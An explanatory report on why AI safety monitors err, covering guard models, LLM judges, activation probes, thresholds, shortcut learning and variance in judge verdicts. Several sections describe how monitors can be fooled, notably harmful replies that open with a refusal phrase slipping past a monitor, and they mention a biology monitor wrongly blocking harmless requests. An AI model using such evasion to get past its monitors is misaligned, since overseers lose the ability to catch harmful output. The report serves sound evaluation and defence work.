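# Are the errors of AI safety monitors random, or caused by misleading features of the text?

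## What safety monitors do and the ways they can be wrong

A safety monitor is an automatic system that scores an AI model's input, output or internal state for harm. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) run monitors because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply anyway. When the score is high enough, the company can block the answer, stop it partway through or pass the request to a less capable model.

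Safety monitors miss some unsafe text and flag some harmless text. Some of these errors may be random, in which case the same monitor might classify the same text differently on a second run. Others may occur because the monitor reacts to features that merely tend to accompany harm or its absence, such as an alarming word, a refusal phrase or the tone of a textbook. Most monitors probably make both kinds of error, but the proportion of each is an open question.

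### Guard models, LLM judges and activation probes

A guard model is a language model trained to label requests or outputs as safe or unsafe. Well-known examples are WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard. A guard reads the text of the request, either alone or with the reply. It needs no access to the internals of the model it monitors, so a provider can use one guard for many different models, as *D²-Monitor* (2026) points out. However, the guard adds an extra model call for every request.

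An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model given a written instruction to grade the safety of a text. The operator sends the model the instruction and the text together, then extracts a verdict from its answer. Judges are flexible because the instruction is easy to rewrite, but they are expensive to run on every output. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) also warns that a judge is itself a black box that may have blind spots.

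An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations rather than text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each of the model's layers produces for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, the linear probe, which multiplies the activations at each token by learned weights, averages the results over the passage and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Such a probe can be tiny: *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) lists one with 5,377 parameters, compared with about 8 billion for a version of Llama Guard. It also needs little extra computation, since the monitored model has already computed the activations, but the operator has to train a new probe for each model. Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues work, has put probes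 into its public Gemini service, though their study covers only the monitoring of requests.

Whether a monitor judges the request or the reply matters a lot, because it can be right about the request and wrong about what the model did with it. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put about 6,000 requests to seven open models and collected 41,944 pairs of request and reply. Just over half of the requests were labeled "malicious", but only 3.66% of the replies were harmful, and the request and reply labels agreed in 50.46% of pairs. Most of the disagreement came from malicious requests that received safe replies. Part of the gap is a matter of definition, because two of the four sources of requests used "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions, whether or not the aim was harmful.

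### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss is an unsafe item that the monitor passes, and a false alarm is a safe item that it flags. The following invented counts describe a monitor that has checked 10,000 outputs. Of these, 4% are unsafe, which is close to the share Mishra and colleagues found.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs | 100 | 300 (misses) | 400 |
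| Safe outputs | 200 (false alarms) | 9,400 | 9,600 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The monitor classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 outputs correctly, so its accuracy is 95%, but it misses three quarters of the unsafe ones. A monitor that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 96%, because 96% of the outputs are safe.

Rarity also spoils the flags themselves. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the formula for a stated base rate. If a share π of all items is unsafe, and the monitor flags a share d of the unsafe items and a share f of the safe ones, then

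precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

In the table, this is one third. Real base rates can be far lower. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the outputs of its GPT-5.4 Thinking model would not violate its harassment policy, which means fewer than 5 violations in 10,000 outputs. At that base rate, a monitor that caught 90% of violations and raised false alarms on only 1% of safe outputs would have a precision of about 4%, or about 24 false alarms for every correct flag.

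Most monitors give each item a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which items are flagged. Suppose two unsafe outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.45 yields one miss and one false alarm. Lowering it to 0.3 removes the miss, and raising it to 0.6 removes the false alarm, but no threshold removes both, because one safe output scores higher than an unsafe one. AUROC measures the quality of this ranking as the probability that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this example, the unsafe output scores higher in five of the six possible unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

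Since AUROC ignores the threshold, a monitor can rank cases well and still classify them poorly. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested guards on descriptions of cases that did or did not break a regulation. Qwen3Guard reached an AUROC of 0.908, but at its default threshold its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of violations caught, was only 0.158. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised F1 to 0.804. Errors of this sort are weak evidence of what the guard had learned, because they came from a threshold that was wrong for the task.

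Operators often set a limit on false alarms and accept whatever misses follow. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions. At those thresholds, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions, and an LLM reading the text caught 72.7%. Setting a threshold this way requires scores that vary smoothly. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before it answers and puts 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly 0 or 1. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its detections.

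Choosing a threshold carefully cannot make up for a weak score. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied a thresholding method to Llama Guard's scores for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and the share of unsafe conversations caught stayed below 80%. The same method caught nearly all the unsafe conversations in a different dataset, where the scores came from a model that its developers had tuned for that data.

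Outputs seem to be harder to judge than requests. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), the best guard in each comparison had an average AUROC of 0.965 on requests and 0.855 on the model's behaviour. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on requests, final replies and reasoning traces (the working that some models write out before they answer), and 14 did best on requests. WildGuard's F1 fell from 86% on requests to 70% on final replies and 60% on reasoning traces. Results for monitors that read requests may therefore not hold for monitors that read outputs.

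### Five reasons for one miss

Mishra and colleagues use the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. Suppose a model replies "I can't help with that" but then lists the steps anyway. The reference label is "unsafe" but the monitor passes the reply, so the evaluator records a miss. At least five things could have gone wrong.

The verdict may contain random noise, which is variation that no feature of the item predicts and that averaging over independent repeats reduces. For example, the monitor might flag a reply on eight runs out of ten, and the evaluator might see one of the other two. Training can also introduce noise. Kramár and colleagues found that probes with the same design and data varied enough with their random starting weights that the researchers recommend training many and keeping the best. Averaging can reduce this noise only across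 newly trained probes, because rerunning the same probe would reproduce its score.

The monitor may also be right and the reference label wrong, or at least open to dispute. If the steps amount to "try the password printed on the router", some reviewers would call them harmless. The two people who checked 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues gave the same label 92.57% of the time, but one marked 161 replies as harmful and the other 103. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined verdicts that conflicted with the labels in the WildGuard benchmark. Some conflicts involved replies much like this one, which refuse and then comply. The benchmark records refusal and harm as separate answers, and combining them into a single verdict loses information. Other conflicts came from borderline cases on which definitions of harm differ.

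A third possibility is that the monitor had too little training data. It may have been trained on hardly any examples about breaking into networks, and more of them would teach it to recognise the steps. Sometimes the shortage affects a whole class of inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short requests because training on long ones took over ten times the resources, and standard probe designs then did badly on long requests. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor is trained on and the data it receives in use.

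The opening words may also have caused the miss. If someone deletes "I can't help with that" but leaves every step in place, and the monitor now flags the reply, then the phrase changed the verdict without changing the harm, which makes it a structured confounder. Running the monitor again would not fix this error, and more training data in which refusals always came with safe replies would only strengthen the monitor's association between refusals and safety.

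Finally, the monitor may lack the information it needs to judge a case. A monitor that reads only the reply can't tell whether the steps are for someone who has lost the password to their own router or for someone breaking into another person's network. More examples of such replies would not help. The monitor would need to see the request, and even then the user might be lying. Sadhu and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which guards such as Llama Guard 3 work from a fixed list of harms and never receive the regulation that determines whether something is a violation. In biology, the work itself can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

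### What "confounder" means

In statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them appear together even when neither affects the other. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) applies the idea to programs that classify film reviews as positive or negative. If a search engine tends to return favourable reviews of famous films, the word "Titanic" will appear mostly in positive reviews, even though the title does not make a review positive. The confounder is the way the reviews were collected, which produced both the word and the label.

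For safety monitors, the common cause is often the way developers made the training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers had aligned models, which tend to refuse harmful requests, write the safe examples and unaligned models write the harmful ones, so refusal phrases appeared together with the "safe" label. Strictly, the confounder is the choice of which model writes each example, and the refusal phrase is the feature that carries the confounding into the monitor. This report uses "structured confounder" somewhat loosely to mean the feature itself, which is something other than harm that goes along with the harm label in the data and also affects the monitor's verdict. Both conditions must hold; a feature that goes along with the label but doesn't affect the verdict, for example, causes no errors.

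Joshi and colleagues draw a distinction that complicates the search for such features. A feature's necessity is how likely the label is to change if the feature changes, and its sufficiency is how likely the feature is to produce the label when added to an item that lacks it. "Titanic" scores low on both. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, since it often reverses the meaning of a sentence but does not determine that meaning alone. A refusal phrase in front of the Wi-Fi steps does not make them safe, so a monitor can ignore it there without loss. The name of a poison is more like "not". Swapping it for the name of a spice may make a dangerous recipe harmless, but its presence in a crime novel does not make the novel dangerous. A monitor that flags every mention of the poison is making an error, but it would make worse errors if it ignored the word entirely.

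### Equal error rates, different failures

Suppose two monitors check the same 400 unsafe outputs, 40 of which open with a refusal phrase. Monitor A misses 4 of those 40 and 36 of the other 360. Monitor B misses all 40 and catches the other 360. Both have a miss rate of 10%, and if they also raise the same number of false alarms, a table of counts like the one above would be identical for both.

Monitors A and B are very different to someone who wants to misuse the model. Each attempt against A has roughly a one in ten chance of getting through, and the operator can act on the flags from failed attempts. B misses every attempt in which the attacker makes the model begin its answer with an apology, so the operator sees nothing.

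In practice, a monitor's misses can be concentrated where the target model offers no protection of its own. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) divided 647 requests by whether the target model answered them. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the requests that the model refused and 4% of those that it answered. The pooled figure of about 15% hides this difference.

False alarms can also cluster on one subject and mostly affect the users who ask about it. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, its monitors blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to the less capable Opus 5. Someone asking about a lab result would have been blocked constantly, while a programmer might never have noticed. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that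 some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said such interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. In August, Anthropic rewrote the monitor's rules and retrained it, which cut the biology blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. The false alarms had clustered on biology because Anthropic deliberately drew the boundary wide enough to block a margin of questions that were very likely harmless. A cluster of errors can thus result from a decision about risk, so it does not by itself show that a confounder caused them.

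## What theory predicts for random and for structured errors

An operator whose monitor keeps missing unsafe outputs can collect more training data, run the monitor several times on each output, or add a second monitor. Whether any of these measures helps depends on what causes the errors, and we can work out much of the answer with simple probability.

### A monitor with two cues

Suppose a monitor receives only two yes-or-no cues about each output. The true cue might be whether the text contains working instructions for something dangerous. It agrees with the harm label 85% of the time, since such instructions can be hard to recognise. The misleading cue might be whether the reply lacks a refusal phrase. It agrees with the label 95% of the time in the training data, but only because of how the developers collected their examples. Safe and unsafe outputs are equally common. The cues are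 independent given the label, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other among unsafe outputs or among safe ones.

In 10,000 training examples, the cues would then be right and wrong this often:

| True cue | Misleading cue | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8,075 |
| Right | Wrong | 425 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,425 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 75 |

The cues conflict in 1,850 examples, and the misleading cue is right in 77% of those. A classifier therefore makes the fewest training errors by following the misleading cue in every conflict.

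The same result follows from the weights that a classifier should give to independent cues. If a cue agrees with the label a fraction p of the time, its weight should be the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the true cue and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the misleading one. The classifier adds a cue's weight to the score if the cue points to harm and subtracts it otherwise, then labels the text "unsafe" if the total is positive. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.73, the true cue can make the score more or less extreme but can never change the verdict.

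A monitor that relies only on the misleading cue, refusal phrases, is the best possible classifier for the training data, with an error of 5%. If refusal phrases are equally common in harmful and safe replies once the monitor is in use, its error rises to 50%. A monitor that used only the true cue would have an error of 15% in both settings.

Moving the threshold recovers only part of the lost performance. The two-cue monitor's AUROC falls from 0.98 in training to about 0.68 in use, while the true cue alone would give 0.85. The operator's best options are to flag an output only when both cues point to harm, or to flag it when at least one does. Both policies have an error rate of 32.5%.

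*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. The paper describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, each shape always appeared in its own two corners, and the network learned the corners instead of the shapes. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes moved. If the test pictures resemble the training pictures, accuracy doesn't show whether a network is using shape or location.

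### What more data does

A real monitor has to estimate its weights from a sample. The estimate of the misleading cue's 95% agreement has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points with 100 examples and about 0.2 points with 10,000. As the sample grows, the weights converge to 2.94 and 1.73, which are correct for the training data but wrong for the outputs the monitor will be used on.

Consider a simple learner that follows whichever cue agreed with more of the labels in its sample and picks one at random if they tie. With 20 examples, luck puts the true cue ahead in about 8% of samples and produces a tie in another 13%. With 200 examples, the true cue comes out ahead less than once in a thousand samples. The average errors follow from these chances:

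| Training data | Error on data of the original kind | Error where the misleading cue is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| 20 examples | 6.5% | 45% |
| 200 examples | 5% | 50% |
| 20,000 examples | 5% | 50% |
| 20,000 examples, misleading cue balanced | 15% | 15% |

In this example, extra data lowers the error that the developers measure and raises the one that users experience.

In the last row, refusal phrases appear equally often in safe and unsafe examples, so the misleading cue agrees with the label 50% of the time and its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Balancing only part of the data can be enough. If developers start with 10,000 examples of the original kind and add slightly more than 2,860 balanced ones, the misleading cue's overall agreement drops below 85% and the verdict starts to follow the true cue. Adding a million more examples of the original kind instead would not change the verdict.

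Balancing raises the error on the original test set from 5% to 15%, so a team that chose between monitors by their scores on that set would keep the worse one. Developers also have to find every feature that carries the same information. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned to favour men. Removing the applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

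The outlook is more hopeful when the true cue is the better predictor but is harder to learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total for a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the number of examples multiplied by the extra bits needed per label under that rule. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and the true rule takes 1,100, but the shortcut needs 0.2 more bits per label. The shortcut has the smaller total below 5,000 examples, and the true rule has the smaller total above that.

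In the two-cue example, this change never happens. Predicting from the misleading cue takes about 0.29 bits per label, compared with about 0.61 for the true cue, so each new example increases the misleading cue's advantage.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits whose colours and watermarks also correlated with the label. The dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. In one series, networks relied mostly on the digit's shape when given a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when given more. The watermarks were hard to memorise but predicted the label better. If the same happens in safety monitors, a very large dataset might teach a monitor to recognise features that would not be worth learning from a smaller one, such as the writing style of the model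 that produced the harmful examples.

### What label errors do to a learning curve

A learning curve plots error against the amount of training data, and wrong reference labels put a floor under it. If a monitor's real error rate is ε and a share e of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured error is

ε(1 − e) + (1 − ε)e.

If 5% of labels are wrong, a perfect monitor has a measured error of 5%, and a monitor with a real error of 5% has a measured error of 9.5%. No amount of training data can bring the measured error below 5%.

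Disputed labels have the same effect. The two reviewers who checked request-reply pairs for Mishra and colleagues disagreed on 7.43% of them. A monitor contradicts one of the reviewers on every disputed pair, so its error rates against the two must add up to at least 7.43%, an average of at least 3.7%.

Random mistakes in the training labels do less damage. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the cues in the example agree with the labels 81.5% and 90.5% of the time. Both figures are lower than before, but their order is the same. A learner needs more examples to tell which cue is better, but it still reaches the same rule.

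Structured errors are worse than random ones because testing may not reveal them. If reviewers mark every reply that names a poison as unsafe, the monitor learns to do the same, and its false alarms count as correct on a test set labelled by those reviewers. The measured error then falls towards zero as training data grows, while the real error stays the same.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides a classifier's error into three parts. Estimation error is the gap between the trained classifier and the best one of the same design. Approximation error is the gap between the best classifier of that design and the best of any design. The remainder is Bayes error, which includes disagreement between labellers. Better data collection can reduce Bayes error, but training can't.

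With a confounder, the split between Bayes error and estimation error depends on which data the monitor is tested on. On the training data, the two-cue monitor's 5% error is all Bayes error. On outputs where the misleading cue is uninformative, its error is 50%, of which 15 points are Bayes error and 35 are estimation error, because a classifier of the same design could reach 15%. More training data of the same kind would not reduce those 35 points, although people usually expect more data to shrink estimation error. When a monitor's error stops falling as training data is added, the monitor may therefore have reached the limit set by its labels or may be relying on a shortcut, and the shape of the curve alone is not enough to tell which.

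### Repeating and combining verdicts

Suppose five independent verdicts on an output each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058.

When each verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority of nine verdicts is wrong about 2% of the time. But if the errors all have the same cause, the verdicts are right or wrong together, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time no matter how many verdicts there are.

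Most real monitors probably fall in between. For example, a monitor might always be wrong on 15% of outputs because of a confounder and have a 5.9% chance of being wrong on each of the others. Its overall error is again 20%, but taking a majority vote over five runs lowers this only to 15.2%. The size of the drop is a rough measure of how much of the error was random.

This measure covers only noise from sources that vary between repeats. For example, a trained probe gives the same result each time it is run on the same text, so rerunning it would suggest that none of its errors are random, even if an unlucky set of starting weights caused many of them. Voting can also make errors on individual outputs more likely. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on an output in 80% of runs, a majority vote over five runs is wrong 94% of the time.

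For scores rather than verdicts, the corresponding quantity is the variance of an average. Suppose m monitors score the same set of outputs, their errors all have variance s², and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r. The variance of the sum has m terms of s² and m(m − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the mean:

s²(r + (1 − r)/m).

When the scores of m monitors are averaged and each monitor's error has variance s², the variance of the average error depends on how correlated the errors are. If they are uncorrelated, it is s²/m, which shrinks towards zero as monitors are added. If they are perfectly correlated, it stays at s². With a correlation of 0.4, five monitors reduce the variance to 0.52s² and a hundred reduce it to 0.406s², but adding more cannot reduce it below 0.4s². Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the same limit as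 a number of effective votes, m/(1 + (m − 1)r), where r is the correlation between errors. This number cannot exceed 1/r. In that paper, nine language models that judged the logical relation between short texts were worth about two effective votes.

The formula applies to different monitors scoring many outputs, where a shared confounder shows up as correlation. The confounder can't be detected from repeated scores of a single output. If a refusal phrase lowers every score by the same amount, the scores scatter around a value that is too low, and averaging them only estimates that value more precisely.

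### Why networks rely on features that are easy to extract

The two-cue monitor relies on the misleading cue because that cue is the better predictor in training. Neural networks sometimes rely on a misleading cue even when it is the worse predictor.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this with two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. The researchers built artificial datasets in which a "core" feature pointed to the right label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature did so no more often. They made the shortcut more available by giving it larger values in the input. When the difference in availability was big enough, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even when the shortcut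 was less predictive. This effect was stronger in deeper networks. In a version with images, a network relied too much on the colour of a large circle and too little on the colour of a small square.

The same paper also includes a theoretical result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Suppose each feature has an availability a and average values of μ and −μ for the two labels. A network with ReLU units (a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs) is then more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. High availability can therefore make up for low predictivity. The proof relies on several approximations, but the result agrees with the experiments.

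Some features of a text are presumably much easier for safety monitors to detect than others. A monitor can detect an alarming word directly, but recognising that a polite chemistry lesson would help someone make a weapon requires information from many sentences and knowledge of chemistry.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found an extreme version of this preference. One feature in its artificial data could separate the two classes with a single cut-off, but with only 95% accuracy. Each of the other features could separate them perfectly but needed six cut-offs, because the classes alternated in seven bands. Networks trained on all the features reached about 95% accuracy and used only the simple one. Scrambling the others had no effect on their classifications. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the banded ones from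 the same amount of data and reached 100% accuracy.

The networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment had enough data to learn a perfect rule but didn't learn it. This is a problem for the more hopeful reading of Marty and colleagues' theory, in which an ideal learner changes to a more predictive rule once it has enough data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes such failures to greedy training, in which networks learn the simplest features first and never revise them.

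A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when a simple, perfectly accurate feature is available. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number was the label itself. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random. The classifier got every training example right, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

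This happens because the usual training method tends towards the classifier that separates the classes by a given margin with the smallest weights. The shortcut's values are large, so even a small weight on it has a big effect. Relying on the shortcut alone misclassifies the tenth of the examples in which it is wrong, but with 298 random numbers available, the classifier can memorise those examples individually. Puli and colleagues show that training methods which push all examples towards the same margin reduce the problem.

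Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, prove that availability does not bias linear networks. The two results are compatible because the proof treats training as a regression on two features, with no random numbers to memorise. Activation probes are often linear, but they read thousands of numbers per token, so being linear probably doesn't guarantee that they avoid shortcuts.

Balancing the data may not be enough either. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to say whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut agreed with the label in half of the training examples, none of 30 two-layer networks learned the true rule. When it agreed in 90% of them, 23 of 30 did. Chou and Hoang argue that once a network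 has learned the shortcut, it learns almost nothing more from the examples that fit it, so the exceptions drive the rest of training. Their evidence for this mechanism is correlational. The pattern reversed in one-layer networks with a single attention head, where a third learned the rule from balanced data and none did at 90%.

Odd and even sums are an unusually hard test, because knowing four of the five numbers gives no hint of the answer. Harm is usually easier to learn gradually, since each dangerous detail in a reply is some evidence of it. But the experiment shows a limitation of the two-cue example, which assumes that a monitor can read the true cue. Balancing removes the benefit of using a shortcut, but the monitor may still not learn anything better.

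### When agreement is a poor warning

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Operators can treat disagreement among its members as a warning that a case is uncertain, which works when the members make different errors. But if the monitors in an ensemble have all learned to follow the same misleading cue, they agree on every output, including the wrong ones, so these errors produce no warning.

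Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with a noisier version of their data, in which the simple feature was right only 75% of the time. A single network was 75% accurate, and so were ensembles of three, five and ten networks, because every member relied on the same feature and misclassified the same items.

Shortcuts can also increase disagreement. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups, then showed them zeros, which were not in the training data. When the training images had been coloured by group, the members mostly gave confident answers that contradicted each other. Without the colours, their disagreement varied widely from image to image. But when the shortcut was a single coloured pixel present in every training image, the members began to agree again late in training. The researchers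 point out that shortcut learning can occur without conflict if all members learn the same shortcut.

It probably matters whether the shortcut is missing or present but misleading. The zeros came from the original, uncoloured dataset, so networks that depended on colour had no cue to use and could easily have given different answers. By contrast, putting a refusal phrase before harmful instructions gives the monitors the feature they learned, so the theory predicts that they will confidently agree on the wrong answer.

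*Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposes training ensemble members to give different answers on unfamiliar data, so that a later member has to find a feature that the earlier ones ignored. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that rewarding differences between members improved on ordinary ensembles in larger image classifiers but did not appear to help language models. This result is discouraging for monitoring, because guard models and LLM judges are language models.

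### Where noise and structure mix

Random and structured errors are most distinct when there is plenty of data and one shortcut is clearly the easiest to learn. With little data, noise can determine which shortcut a monitor learns.

In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, all the features were equally simple and equally predictive, and the training set was small. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights relied on different features. Each network was about 75% accurate. Ensembles of five were roughly 15 percentage points more accurate than that, and ensembles of ten roughly 20.

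Errors caused by a network's choice of feature are random across retrained networks, because the choice varies randomly from one training run to the next. Averaging over many such networks therefore removes much of its effect. But the choice is fixed within any one network, so the errors it causes there are structured.

The reverse can happen too, as Puli and colleagues' linear classifier shows. It followed the shortcut for structural reasons and memorised the random numbers in the training examples where the shortcut failed. On new examples of that type, it was right only about 30% of the time, and each prediction depended partly on random numbers unrelated to the label. The shortcut explains the classifier's low accuracy on these examples overall, but no meaningful feature would explain which ones it got right.

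## Studies that score the same item many times

If a judge reads the same reply twice and changes its verdict, nothing about the reply can explain the change. Researchers can therefore measure random noise by running the judge on the same item several times. They can then change the judge, the wording of its instruction or its temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each token) and measure how much more the verdicts vary.

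### Splitting the variation

Suppose two judges score the harm in two replies from 0 to 10, three times each:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Reply 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 |

Each judge's scores for a given reply vary by about a point from run to run. This is replicate noise, and more runs would average it out. Judge B scores 2.5 points higher than judge A on average, so it is stricter in general. But general strictness can't explain why the gap is 4 points on reply 1 and only 1 point on reply 2. Statisticians call this variation in the gap an interaction between item and judge.

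Generalisability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variance comes from each of these sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to LLM ratings of language learners and separates effects that reorder items from those that shift every score equally. Moving the threshold corrects only the equal shifts.

### Where the variance in safety verdicts comes from

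Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used this approach on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for the work. Four models answered 36 requests, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 replies. Three judges rated the replies, and the full design used five wordings of the instruction and eight runs per combination. The judges rated about 94% of the replies safe. Most of the variation came from the other 6%, where they disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

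Messing models the verdict Y on item i, under instruction v, at temperature h, from judge m, as a sum:

Y = μ + αᵢ + φᵥ + τₕ + λₘ + (αφ)ᵢᵥ + (ατ)ᵢₕ + (φτ)ᵥₕ + (αλ)ᵢₘ + (φλ)ᵥₘ + ε + ρ

The term μ is the overall average. The next four terms are the separate effects of the item, the instruction, the temperature and the judge, so λₘ is judge m's general strictness. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, (αλ)ᵢₘ is how much more harshly judge m scores item i than its general strictness predicts. The term ε covers more complicated interactions, which stay the same from run to run, and ρ is replicate noise, which changes on every run.

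The analysis then estimates how much each term contributes to the variance of the average verdict, which is the number a benchmark reports:

| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| General strictness of the judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Interaction of item and judge | 16.7% |
| Interaction of instruction and judge | 12.4% |
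| Replicate noise | below 0.5% |
| Every other source | below 5% each |

The three sources that involve the judge add up to 73%. Removing any one judge left this total between 68% and 83%, so a single odd judge doesn't explain it, although three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges differ in general. Messing suggests that a judge much stricter than the rest may need recalibrating or removing, and that a large interaction between item and judge is a reason to review particular cases.

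### One verdict and an average of many

Replicate noise contributes little to the average because it gets divided by so much. With N items, V instructions, M judges and R runs, three of the terms in the variance of the average are

judge strictness: σ²(λ)/M

item and judge: σ²(αλ)/(NM)

replicate noise: σ²(ρ)/(NVMR).

Each extra item, instruction, judge or run reduces the contribution of replicate noise, but only extra judges reduce the contribution of strictness.

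Averaging doesn't reduce the noise in a single verdict. Messing's estimate of replicate variance ranged from 0.001 for replies giving specialised advice to 0.033 for replies about sex crimes. If "safe" counts as 0 and "unsafe" as 1, the chance that two runs disagree is twice this variance, or about 0.2% for specialised advice and 6.6% for sex crimes. A variance of 0.033 corresponds to a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for one verdict, but only 1.5 points for the average of 141 verdicts. Someone estimating a model's overall rate of unsafe replies can therefore mostly ignore replicate noise, but it matters to a user whose reply gets blocked or an operator deciding whether to act on one flag.

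*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) shows the same contrast in evaluations of general answer quality. When the researchers repeated an identical evaluation, 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Changing the judge moved the score by up to four points. The two models compared were almost evenly matched, so close calls were unusually common, and the researchers warn that safety classification would need to be measured separately.

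The same formula shows how best to spend money on extra verdicts. Messing projected that, compared with a baseline of one judge, one instruction and one run per item, three judges with three instructions each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all three judges eight times with each of the five instructions would cost 120 times as much as the baseline and cut the error by only a further 5%.

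### Why more items can make an estimate more misleading

Evaluators often calculate a confidence interval from the spread of one judge's verdicts across items. This interval shrinks as they add items, but it stays centred on that judge's average verdict.

Suppose an average judge would call 6% of a model's outputs unsafe, and that individual judges' rates vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An evaluator picks one judge at random and calculates a 95% interval in the usual way:

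| Items | Margin reported | Chance that the interval contains 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.7 points | 87% |
| 1,000 | ±1.5 points | 51% |
| 10,000 | ±0.5 points | 18% |

With 100 items, the interval is wide enough to cover most differences between judges. As the sample grows to 10,000, the interval narrows around the rate that one judge reports and will usually exclude the rate the evaluator wanted to know.

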